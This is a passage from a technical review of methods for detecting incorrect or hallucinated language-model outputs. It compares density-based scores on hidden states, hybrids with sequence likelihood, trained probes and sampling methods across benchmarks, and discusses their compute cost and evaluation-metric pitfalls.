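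The rank sum was also high for some clear failures within one dataset. The three CNN/Daily Mail summaries with the highest sums were two copies of "All images are copyrighted" and the vague sentence about *Poldark*.

### Hybrid uncertainty quantification

A rank sum combines the density and likelihood scores in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar outputs. Hybrid uncertainty quantification, which Vazhentsev and colleagues developed for text classifiers, instead uses likelihood alone where the density score is low. A later version for text generators uses one minus the sequence probability as the likelihood score $U_L$ and a density-based score as $U_D$.

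1. Compute both scores for a held-out set $A$ of answers.
2. Choose a density threshold $\delta_1$. The held-out answers at or below it form the familiar set $F$.
3. If a new answer's density score is at or below $\delta_1$, use the rank of its likelihood score within $F$. If its likelihood score also exceeds a second threshold $\delta_2$, use the rank within all of $A$ instead.
4. If its density score is above $\delta_1$, use a weighted sum of the two ranks within $A$.

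With $R(U, A)$ for the rank of a score $U$ within $A$, the formula is

$$U_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} R(U_L, F) & \text{if } U_D \le \delta_1,\ U_L \le \delta_2 \\ R(U_L, A) & \text{if } U_D \le \delta_1,\ U_L > \delta_2 \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_D, A) + \alpha\,R(U_L, A) & \text{if } U_D > \delta_1 \end{cases}$$

The researchers tune $\alpha$ and both thresholds by grid search on held-out data, keeping the values that best separate good answers from bad. The weighted sum includes likelihood because models often generalize beyond their training data, so their probabilities remain partly informative on unfamiliar inputs.

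Suppose there are 1,000 held-out answers, of which 200 count as familiar, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| New answer | Density rank | Likelihood rank | Rule | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, moderate hesitation | 150 | 600 | Rank among the 200 familiar answers | 120 |
| Familiar, strong hesitation | 150 | 970 | Rank among all 1,000 | 970 |
| Unfamiliar, little hesitation | 700 | 300 | Weighted sum | 500 |

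A familiar answer can score at most about 200 unless its likelihood is exceptionally low. This limit makes sense only if familiar answers are usually right. The original grid for the first threshold appears to allow at most 20% of the data to count as familiar (the paper lists the values as 0% to 0.2%, but these are probably fractions). If so, most outputs would get the weighted rank sum.

In the original tests, the researchers classified toxic comments, product reviews and other ambiguous texts. The hybrid with MD as its density score beat both components on six of eight datasets for each of two models. The researchers suspected that the hybrid helped less when the test texts differed from the training texts, so they trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. A hybrid with another Gaussian score improved on its better component by 3.9% to 11% on the four datasets where the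 regression failed almost completely, but the gain was at most 1.9% on the four where the regression had some success.

In Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for the ELECTRA model, the density score did worse than the classifier's output probabilities on three of the four shifted datasets and about as badly on the fourth. The density score therefore probably had little to add on these datasets. Their explanation is that most errors under such a shift come from out-of-distribution texts, which density scores already handle well, but the ELECTRA results don't support this.

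### Adding likelihood to the supervised scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) combined likelihood with their layer-wise regression on token-level distances. One version adds the sequence probability to the regression as a feature. Another applies the hybrid rule to the finished density score.

With RMD, the extra feature raised PRR in 18 of 22 tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and lowered it in three, by at most 0.011. This count uses accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the other datasets. Plain MD gave less stable results. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses.

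| Model and dataset | Distance | Likelihood alone | Density alone | Regression with both | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | RMD | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.646 |
| Llama, MMLU | RMD | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.609 |
| Llama, MedQUAD | RMD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.506 |
| Llama, SciQ | MD | 0.582 | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.577 |
| Llama, XSum | MD | −0.128 | 0.062 | 0.086 | −0.123 |
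| Gemma, MMLU | MD | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.320 | 0.784 |
| Gemma, PubMedQA | MD | −0.214 | 0.076 | 0.297 | −0.225 |

On Llama's MMLU answers, the regression did far better than either score alone, as one would expect if the two scores detect different errors. On TriviaQA, it did much better than density alone but only slightly better than likelihood alone.

The regression with MD did worse than either of the two scores it combines on Llama's SciQ answers and Gemma's MMLU answers. A sum that weighted both scores sensibly would rarely do worse than both, so the regression may have learned weights that suited the training questions but not the test questions. The study does not explain these failures.

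In all four MD rows, the hybrid score is almost the same as likelihood alone, so the density score must have had very little influence. That worked well on SciQ and MMLU, but on XSum and PubMedQA the hybrid did worse than random rejection, even though the density score alone was weakly useful. The researchers tuned the hybrid on the same answers they used to train the regression. This should have made the density score look too good, so it is surprising that they chose settings that gave it so little influence.

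The hybrid stays close to likelihood, which helped it on unfamiliar tasks. In the transfer test described earlier, the regression with RMD and likelihood fell to a PRR of 0.122 on TruthfulQA, while the hybrid scored 0.283 and likelihood alone, which needs no training, scored 0.277. On SciQ, the hybrid scored 0.644, the regression 0.598, and likelihood 0.582. An operator who can't collect graded answers for every task might therefore prefer the hybrid with RMD.

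### Checking individual claims

One can also refine the likelihood before combining it with density. Claim-conditioned probability, introduced by Fadeeva and colleagues, takes the model's most probable alternatives to each word and uses a small entailment model to identify which ones keep the claim's meaning and which contradict it. It then divides the probability of the first group by the total probability of both groups, so uncertainty about wording or about what to mention has little effect.

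This is the more elaborate likelihood score from the earlier fact-checking test on Mistral 7B, where Vazhentsev and colleagues also combined it with density. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a detector catches more false claims with fewer false alarms.

| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's words | 62.0% | 0.271 |
| Density alone (token-level RMD with a regression) | 64.7% | 0.275 |
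| Claim-conditioned probability | 71.6% | 0.388 |
| Hybrid of density and claim-conditioned probability | 75.0% | 0.410 |
| Regression with both | 73.9% | 0.414 |

Removing irrelevant uncertainty from the likelihood score improved the AUROC by 9.6 points, and including the density score added another 3.4. The density score therefore contributed information that the improved likelihood score lacked. However, unlike claim-conditioned probability, the density score was trained on labelled claims, so part of the 3.4-point gain may come from the labels.

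The size of the second gain is uncertain. In the original tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability on Mistral 7B had a margin of ±3 points, though a comparison of two scores on the same claims should be more precise. Those tests mostly relied on an automatic fact-checker, which agreed with human annotators on only 77.2% of a sample of claims. They also used biographies of the most famous people since 1900. Claims about obscure people would better test whether density adds to likelihood on unfamiliar subjects.

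## Accuracy and cost against likelihood and sampling

Density scores built without correctness labels have done much worse than sequence likelihood at detecting bad answers from recent decoder-only models. With labels, they have often beaten both likelihood and sampling-based detectors on the tasks they were trained for, and they use far less compute than sampling.

### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

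Vashurin and colleagues compared about 30 uncertainty scores in their LM-Polygraph benchmark. They tested the density scores on two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B, which were trained to continue text but not tuned to chat. The tasks were four sets of questions (CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k), XSum summaries, and translation from French and German into English. Most datasets supplied up to 2,000 test inputs.

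The density scores used the average of the generated tokens' last-layer hidden states. The table gives the mean PRR over the four question sets and over the summarization and translation tests. SAR is a sampling-based detector that gives more weight to relevant words and to answers that resemble the other samples.

| Score | Questions, Mistral | Questions, Stable LM | Summaries and translations, Mistral | Summaries and translations, Stable LM |
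|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Perplexity | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SAR | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MD | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.14 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Hybrid of MD and likelihood | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The three pure density scores did little better than random rejection. Their small positive averages on questions come mostly from GSM8k, where MD had a PRR of 0.38 on Mistral and 0.29 on Stable LM. On TriviaQA, MD scored −0.14 on both models. Robust density estimation did somewhat better on MMLU, but on Stable LM's summaries, graded by AlignScore, its PRR was −0.59, compared with 0.10 for RMD and −0.09 for sequence likelihood. A density score therefore occasionally beat sequence likelihood.

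Density contributes little to the hybrid's good results on questions. On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, the hybrid's PRR was within 0.01 of perplexity's for both models. The combination clearly helped only on GSM8k, where it reached 0.50 on Stable LM, compared with 0.43 for perplexity and 0.29 for MD. On Mistral, it reached 0.48, but sequence likelihood alone scored 0.47.

The next table extends the earlier comparison of one- and two-character answers to longer outputs. "Mutual entailment" is a sampling-based score that averages how strongly the sampled answers imply one another.

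| Output length in characters | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Mutual entailment | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.14 |

Likelihood works well for very short answers, where sampling takes more computation without improving accuracy. Sampling is clearly better for outputs longer than about 85 characters. MD is poor at every length. The length groups mix different tasks, so some of the changes down each column may come from the task rather than the length.

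These PRR values are labeled "50%", which suggests that they cover rejection of at most half the outputs, so they may not be comparable with the 2025 results below.

### Density scores trained on graded answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues used correctness labels twice in their 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, first to choose the reference answers and then to train the regression over layers. Sequence likelihood, perplexity and the sampling-based detectors use no labels. SAPLMA, a 2023 method, uses them to train a small neural network that predicts correctness from hidden states, which in this study came from the middle layer.

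The next table shows the PRR averaged over all eleven datasets, using accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the rest. The last column gives the increase in running time over ordinary generation with Llama. Both combinations use RMD.

| Detector | Uses labels | Llama | Gemma | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | No | 0.30 | 0.29 | None |
| Perplexity | No | 0.27 | 0.30 | Not reported |
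| Semantic entropy | No | 0.25 | 0.31 | 350% |
| SAR | No | 0.28 | 0.33 | 700% |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.04% |
| Density alone (RMD regression) | Yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Regression on density and likelihood | Yes | 0.44 | 0.47 | 7.6% |
| Hybrid of density and likelihood | Yes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 5.3% |

Density alone scored modestly higher than sequence likelihood on average, but it did better in only 13 of the 22 tests. It did worse on both models for CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, which all have short answers, and better on both for XSum, SAMSum, PubMedQA, MedQUAD and GSM8k, which mostly have longer ones. Adding likelihood to the regression raised the average by about 0.1 on both models.

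The results by dataset show where the regression on both scores is worth using. "Best sampling" is the highest PRR among eight sampling-based detectors. Picking the best detector after seeing the results favours sampling, because an operator would have to choose a detector in advance.

| Dataset | Llama, likelihood | Llama, best sampling | Llama, regression | Gemma, likelihood | Gemma, best sampling | Gemma, regression |
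|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −0.128 | 0.099 | 0.179 | −0.139 | 0.090 | 0.273 |
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.408 | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.362 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.096 | 0.154 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.058 |
| PubMedQA | −0.011 | 0.058 | 0.202 | −0.214 | 0.012 | 0.304 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.575 | −0.071 | 0.111 | 0.528 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.185 | 0.353 | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.368 |
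| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.472 | 0.419 | 0.527 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.543 | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.607 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.714 | 0.702 | 0.772 | 0.776 | 0.790 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.642 | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.344 | 0.816 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.769 |

The regression beat the best sampling-based detector in 15 of 22 tests, with a large lead on medical questions and school mathematics. On TriviaQA, the scores in all three columns are close, so an operator could use likelihood without collecting labels. On CoQA, the regression did worse than plain likelihood with both models.

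The regression was nearly useless on CNN/Daily Mail. With Llama, perplexity scored 0.242 on that dataset, much better than every density-based score. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the density-based scores did worse but do not explain why.

The regression's largest gain over likelihood was on Llama's MMLU answers, but on Gemma's, likelihood scored slightly higher. Llama's likelihood scores may have had a flaw that training on labels can correct. For example, the models could write up to three tokens per answer, and the probability of any tokens after the answer letter would be a poor indicator of whether the letter was right. Factoscope, another detector trained on internal states, also did well on Llama's MMLU answers, scoring 0.727, which suggests that the labels account for at least part of the gain.

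Two results on Gemma show how much training on labels can help. With ROUGE-L as the quality metric, sequence likelihood had a PRR of −0.389 on MedQUAD, and the regression on MD alone had −0.357. A regression on both reached 0.672. On PubMedQA, the figures were −0.526, −0.018 and 0.581. The simplest explanation is that the regression learned to treat a high sequence probability as a sign of a poor answer. Without labels, nothing would indicate that the likelihood score should be reversed. A fair test of density would therefore include a regression on likelihood alone, trained on the same graded answers, but the study has no such control.

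The study gives no margins of error, so small differences in these tables may be due to chance. The TruthfulQA test has only 409 answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues' overall rankings also count the five summary and medical-answer datasets twice, once under ROUGE-L and once under AlignScore. Density works well on four of those five. The averages above count each dataset once.

### Tasks absent from the training data

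The earlier transfer test on Llama, which left one dataset out of training at a time, also covered SAPLMA and Factoscope. The table gives PRR on the dataset left out.

| Left-out dataset | Likelihood (no training) | SAPLMA | Factoscope | Regression | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.129 | 0.101 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
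| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | −0.097 | 0.071 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

SAPLMA and Factoscope did worse than plain likelihood on all five datasets. SAPLMA had reached 0.481 on MMLU with training questions from MMLU, but without them it was slightly worse than random, probably because it had learned what correct summaries and free-form answers look like, and MMLU answers are single letters.

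The regression on density and likelihood transferred better, though it scored below likelihood alone on two datasets. On SAMSum, it scored higher than likelihood under AlignScore but lower under ROUGE-L (0.207 against 0.452).

The hybrid never scored much below likelihood, but it gained almost nothing except on SciQ and MMLU. On the other three datasets, their results differed by 0.011 or less. Oddly, the hybrid did better on MMLU without MMLU training questions (0.770) than with them (0.609), perhaps because the grid search found poor settings in the original test. An operator should not count on a similar gain on another new task.

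### What the distances cost

Vazhentsev and colleagues drew five answers per question for the sampling-based detectors, which raised the running time by 315% to 700%. Comparing the answers' shared wording added the least. Semantic entropy added 350%, and SAR, which compares versions of each answer with words removed, added 700%. Semantic entropy would take longer with the ten samples that Farquhar and colleagues use. The two combinations of density and likelihood added 5.3% and 7.6%.

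A rough count of operations shows whether such a small overhead is plausible. Multiplying a vector of 4,096 numbers by an inverse covariance matrix takes $4{,}096^2$ multiplications and about as many additions. For 32 layers, one set of Gaussians therefore needs

$$32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 1.1 \text{ billion}$$

operations per scored token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion per token. The distances thus add about 7% to the arithmetic for each token they score.

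RMD seems to need twice as much, because it has a second set of Gaussians. But an engineer can subtract the two inverse matrices in advance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = z^T\left(\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)z - 2\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu-\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\right)^T z + \text{constant}$$

Only one matrix per layer remains, so RMD can cost the same as MD.

The detector's share of the arithmetic is lower when the prompt is long. XSum articles average 544 tokens and their summaries 30. The model processes all 574 tokens, but the detector scores only the 30 generated ones, so computing the distances adds about 0.4% to the total arithmetic. Running time also depends on how quickly the hardware can move data. The study doesn't break down its measured overhead, but copying hidden states out of the model and running many small operations may account for much of it.

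Memory is the larger burden. At four bytes per number, the 32 matrices take 2.1 gigabytes, or 4.3 gigabytes with separate matrices for the background. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of width 8,192, one set of matrices would take about 21 gigabytes, more than some graphics cards hold. A detector that scores a single layer of the smaller model needs only 67 megabytes. The matrices are symmetric, so storing half of each would be enough.

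Hidden states take little memory if the detector computes each distance as soon as the state is available and then discards the state. If it stores them at two bytes per number, the hidden states for a 256-token answer take 67 megabytes.

Before using the density score on a task, the operator also has to generate and grade up to 5,000 training answers. A sampling-based detector that draws five answers per question generates that many after 1,000 questions. The density score soon saves computation for a busy service, but it may never do so for a task with a few hundred questions, even without counting the grading.

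### Other cheap detectors that use hidden states

SAPLMA, a simpler way of using the same hidden states, is the closest comparison to density scores in the 2025 tests because it also had labels and added only 0.04% to the running time. The regression on density and likelihood did better than SAPLMA in 18 of 22 tests, but it had likelihood as an extra source of information. Density alone did better than SAPLMA in 13 of 22 tests, with eight of eleven on Llama and five of eleven on Gemma, so measuring distances has only a small advantage over training a classifier. For individual claims in Mistral's biographies, however, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 48.9%, while density alone did somewhat better than chance.

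Methods that use internal states can still require a lot of compute. Factoscope added 300% to the running time and had one of the two worst average rankings on both models. EigenScore needs no labels, but it measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ, so it requires about as much compute as other sampling methods. Semantic entropy had a higher PRR than EigenScore on most datasets.

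LogDet, one of the scores in the 2024 method LLM-Check, measures the spread of the hidden states within a single answer and needs no labels, extra samples or reference set. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares it with other detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using three sets of questions and a language model to judge correctness. LogDet's AUROC averaged 52.0% on Llama and 54.4% on Mistral, close to chance, while semantic entropy reached 76.0% and 71.2%. A detector can apparently infer little about correctness from hidden states unless it has reference texts, other samples or labels to compare them with.

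*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on hidden states from one intermediate layer. One version uses only the question, so it can run while the model is still writing. The other also uses the answer. GPT-4o labelled the training answers as correct or incorrect. The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect answers.

| Model | Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
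|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Semantic entropy | 81.2% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Probe, question only | 82.1% | 79.9% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Probe, with answer | 89.0% | 83.8% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Semantic entropy | 78.5% | 80.2% | 74.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe, question only | 87.3% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe, with answer | 94.0% | 88.4% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
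| Gemma 3 4B | Semantic entropy | 76.1% | 75.5% | 57.9% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Probe, question only | 83.9% | 83.0% | 74.7% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Probe, with answer | 88.8% | 86.0% | 75.9% | 83.1% |

Even the question-only probe beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 tests, so the hidden states of a question contain useful information about whether the model will answer correctly. A density score on the question might miss this information because it weights every unusual feature, relevant or not, whereas the probe learns which features matter. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not test a density score, so this is conjecture.

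The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each test in hindsight. The probe also had far more labels than the density methods in the 2025 study. The collections contain about 5,800 to 31,000 graded answers. The paper's figures for rejecting uncertain answers are hard to interpret because they start from an accuracy of 85.7% for Qwen on TriviaQA, while an appendix gives 56.7%.

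With the layer fixed in advance, the probe transferred well between datasets. Most AUROCs were between 72% and 88% with the question only, and between 75% and 93% with the answer. SAPLMA failed in the leave-one-out test, but the tasks were also different. Three of the four datasets here consist of short factual questions, whereas SAPLMA had to transfer between summaries, medical explanations and answer letters.

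Bhatnagar and colleagues put the extra computation at under 0.1% of that needed to generate one token. If we again count two operations per parameter, this holds only for their smallest probes. Their transformer probes have 4 to 30 million parameters, or 0.06% to 0.43% of a 7-billion-parameter model, and process every token of the question. They still need very little computation. The covariance matrix of one layer of width 4,096 has about 17 million entries, so a density score on a single layer takes about as much computation per token as a mid-sized probe.

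None of these comparisons includes semantic entropy probes, a 2024 method that trains a classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. It needs sampling only during training.

### How ROUGE and answer length change the rankings

Many studies call an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. The score combines the share $P$ of the answer's words that appear in the same order in the reference with the share $R$ of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

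$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", then $P$ is 1/6, $R$ is 1 and $F$ is 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is instead that full sentence and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", $F$ is 0.83 and the false answer counts as correct. With a one-word reference, any correct answer of six or more words falls below the threshold.

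*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much AUROC depends on the method used to label answers as wrong. The table gives the average AUROC over three question sets with ROUGE-L labels and with GPT-4o-mini labels. The models received no example answers in their prompts.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
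| Semantic entropy | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| EigenScore | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| LogDet | 54.5% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 54.4% |

On both models, EigenScore ranks above semantic entropy under ROUGE-L and below it under the judge. Perplexity's AUROC fell most on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, from 85.2% to 58.4%. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower value, but the drop is 31% relative to the original AUROC.

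Three human annotators graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check ROUGE-L and the judge. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74% of the judge's. These percentages exaggerate how often both methods err in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed.

The fixed threshold seems to cause much of the problem. When the researchers compared each metric's continuous scores with the judge's labels, ROUGE had an AUROC of 87.8% on Llama and 82.5% on Mistral, higher than four alternatives, including BERTScore and BLEU. PRR uses quality scores without a threshold, so it avoids this fault, but it still gives higher scores to detectors that favour answers of the same length as the reference.

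Length also helps to detect genuine errors, because wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer. With example answers in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 67.1% on Llama and 69.3% on Mistral. Perplexity reached 78.4% on Llama but only 63.5% on Mistral, where it did worse than length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, which suggests that even a sophisticated detector can mostly measure length.

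*The Illusion of Progress* does not test Mahalanobis distance, but density scores could have the same problem, since length can affect averaged vectors as well as averaged token scores. A regression over layers could learn to use that effect. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not include answer length as a baseline, so their results can't show how much of the density scores' accuracy depends on it. A direct check would be to add length to the regression on likelihood and test whether the distances still improve it.

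In their own results, the choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On Gemma's MedQUAD answers, perplexity scores 0.757 under ROUGE-L, compared with 0.711 for the regression on density and likelihood. Under AlignScore, the regression scores 0.528 and perplexity 0.321. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, one likelihood-based score had a PRR on Stable LM's summaries of 0.61 under ROUGE-L and 0.04 under AlignScore.

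AlignScore can also miss errors in question answering. Vashurin and colleagues use the model's answer as the context and check whether it supports the reference. This method correctly accepts "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". But it may also accept an answer that names Canberra and then gives a false date for its founding, because the reference doesn't mention the date. *The Illusion of Progress* did not test AlignScore, so its criticisms of ROUGE do not show how reliable AlignScore is.

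### Larger, reasoning and closed models

The largest model in these density tests has 12 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues had too little computing power to test a 70-billion-parameter model. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their probe on Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With larger models, the probe's AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro.

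They also report a 12.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro in another measure, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more. This is weaker evidence that detection improves with size, because the measure also rises when the model itself is more accurate. If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, the measure rises by 15 points even with a detector that rejects at random.

Sampling several answers takes a lot of compute when a model reasons for thousands of tokens per answer, so a detector that needs only one generation is more useful there. But an error in one step could have little effect on an average over thousands of tokens, and the 2025 density tests included no answers longer than 256 tokens. Bhatnagar and colleagues state that their probe cannot detect logical errors in reasoning, or systematic errors learned from false training data. On MMLU-Pro, where answers involve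 several steps, their probe's AUROC was 4.9 points higher when the probe used the whole answer instead of the first 5%.

When an online service provides no hidden states, customers have to rely on the text it returns. Vashurin and colleagues tested detectors that use only this text on GPT-4o-mini. Sampling-based detectors worked best on CoQA and TriviaQA. On MMLU, sampling-based detectors reached a PRR of at most 0.32, while asking the model in a second message for its confidence in several possible answers reached 0.44. Both approaches take more computation than reading hidden states.
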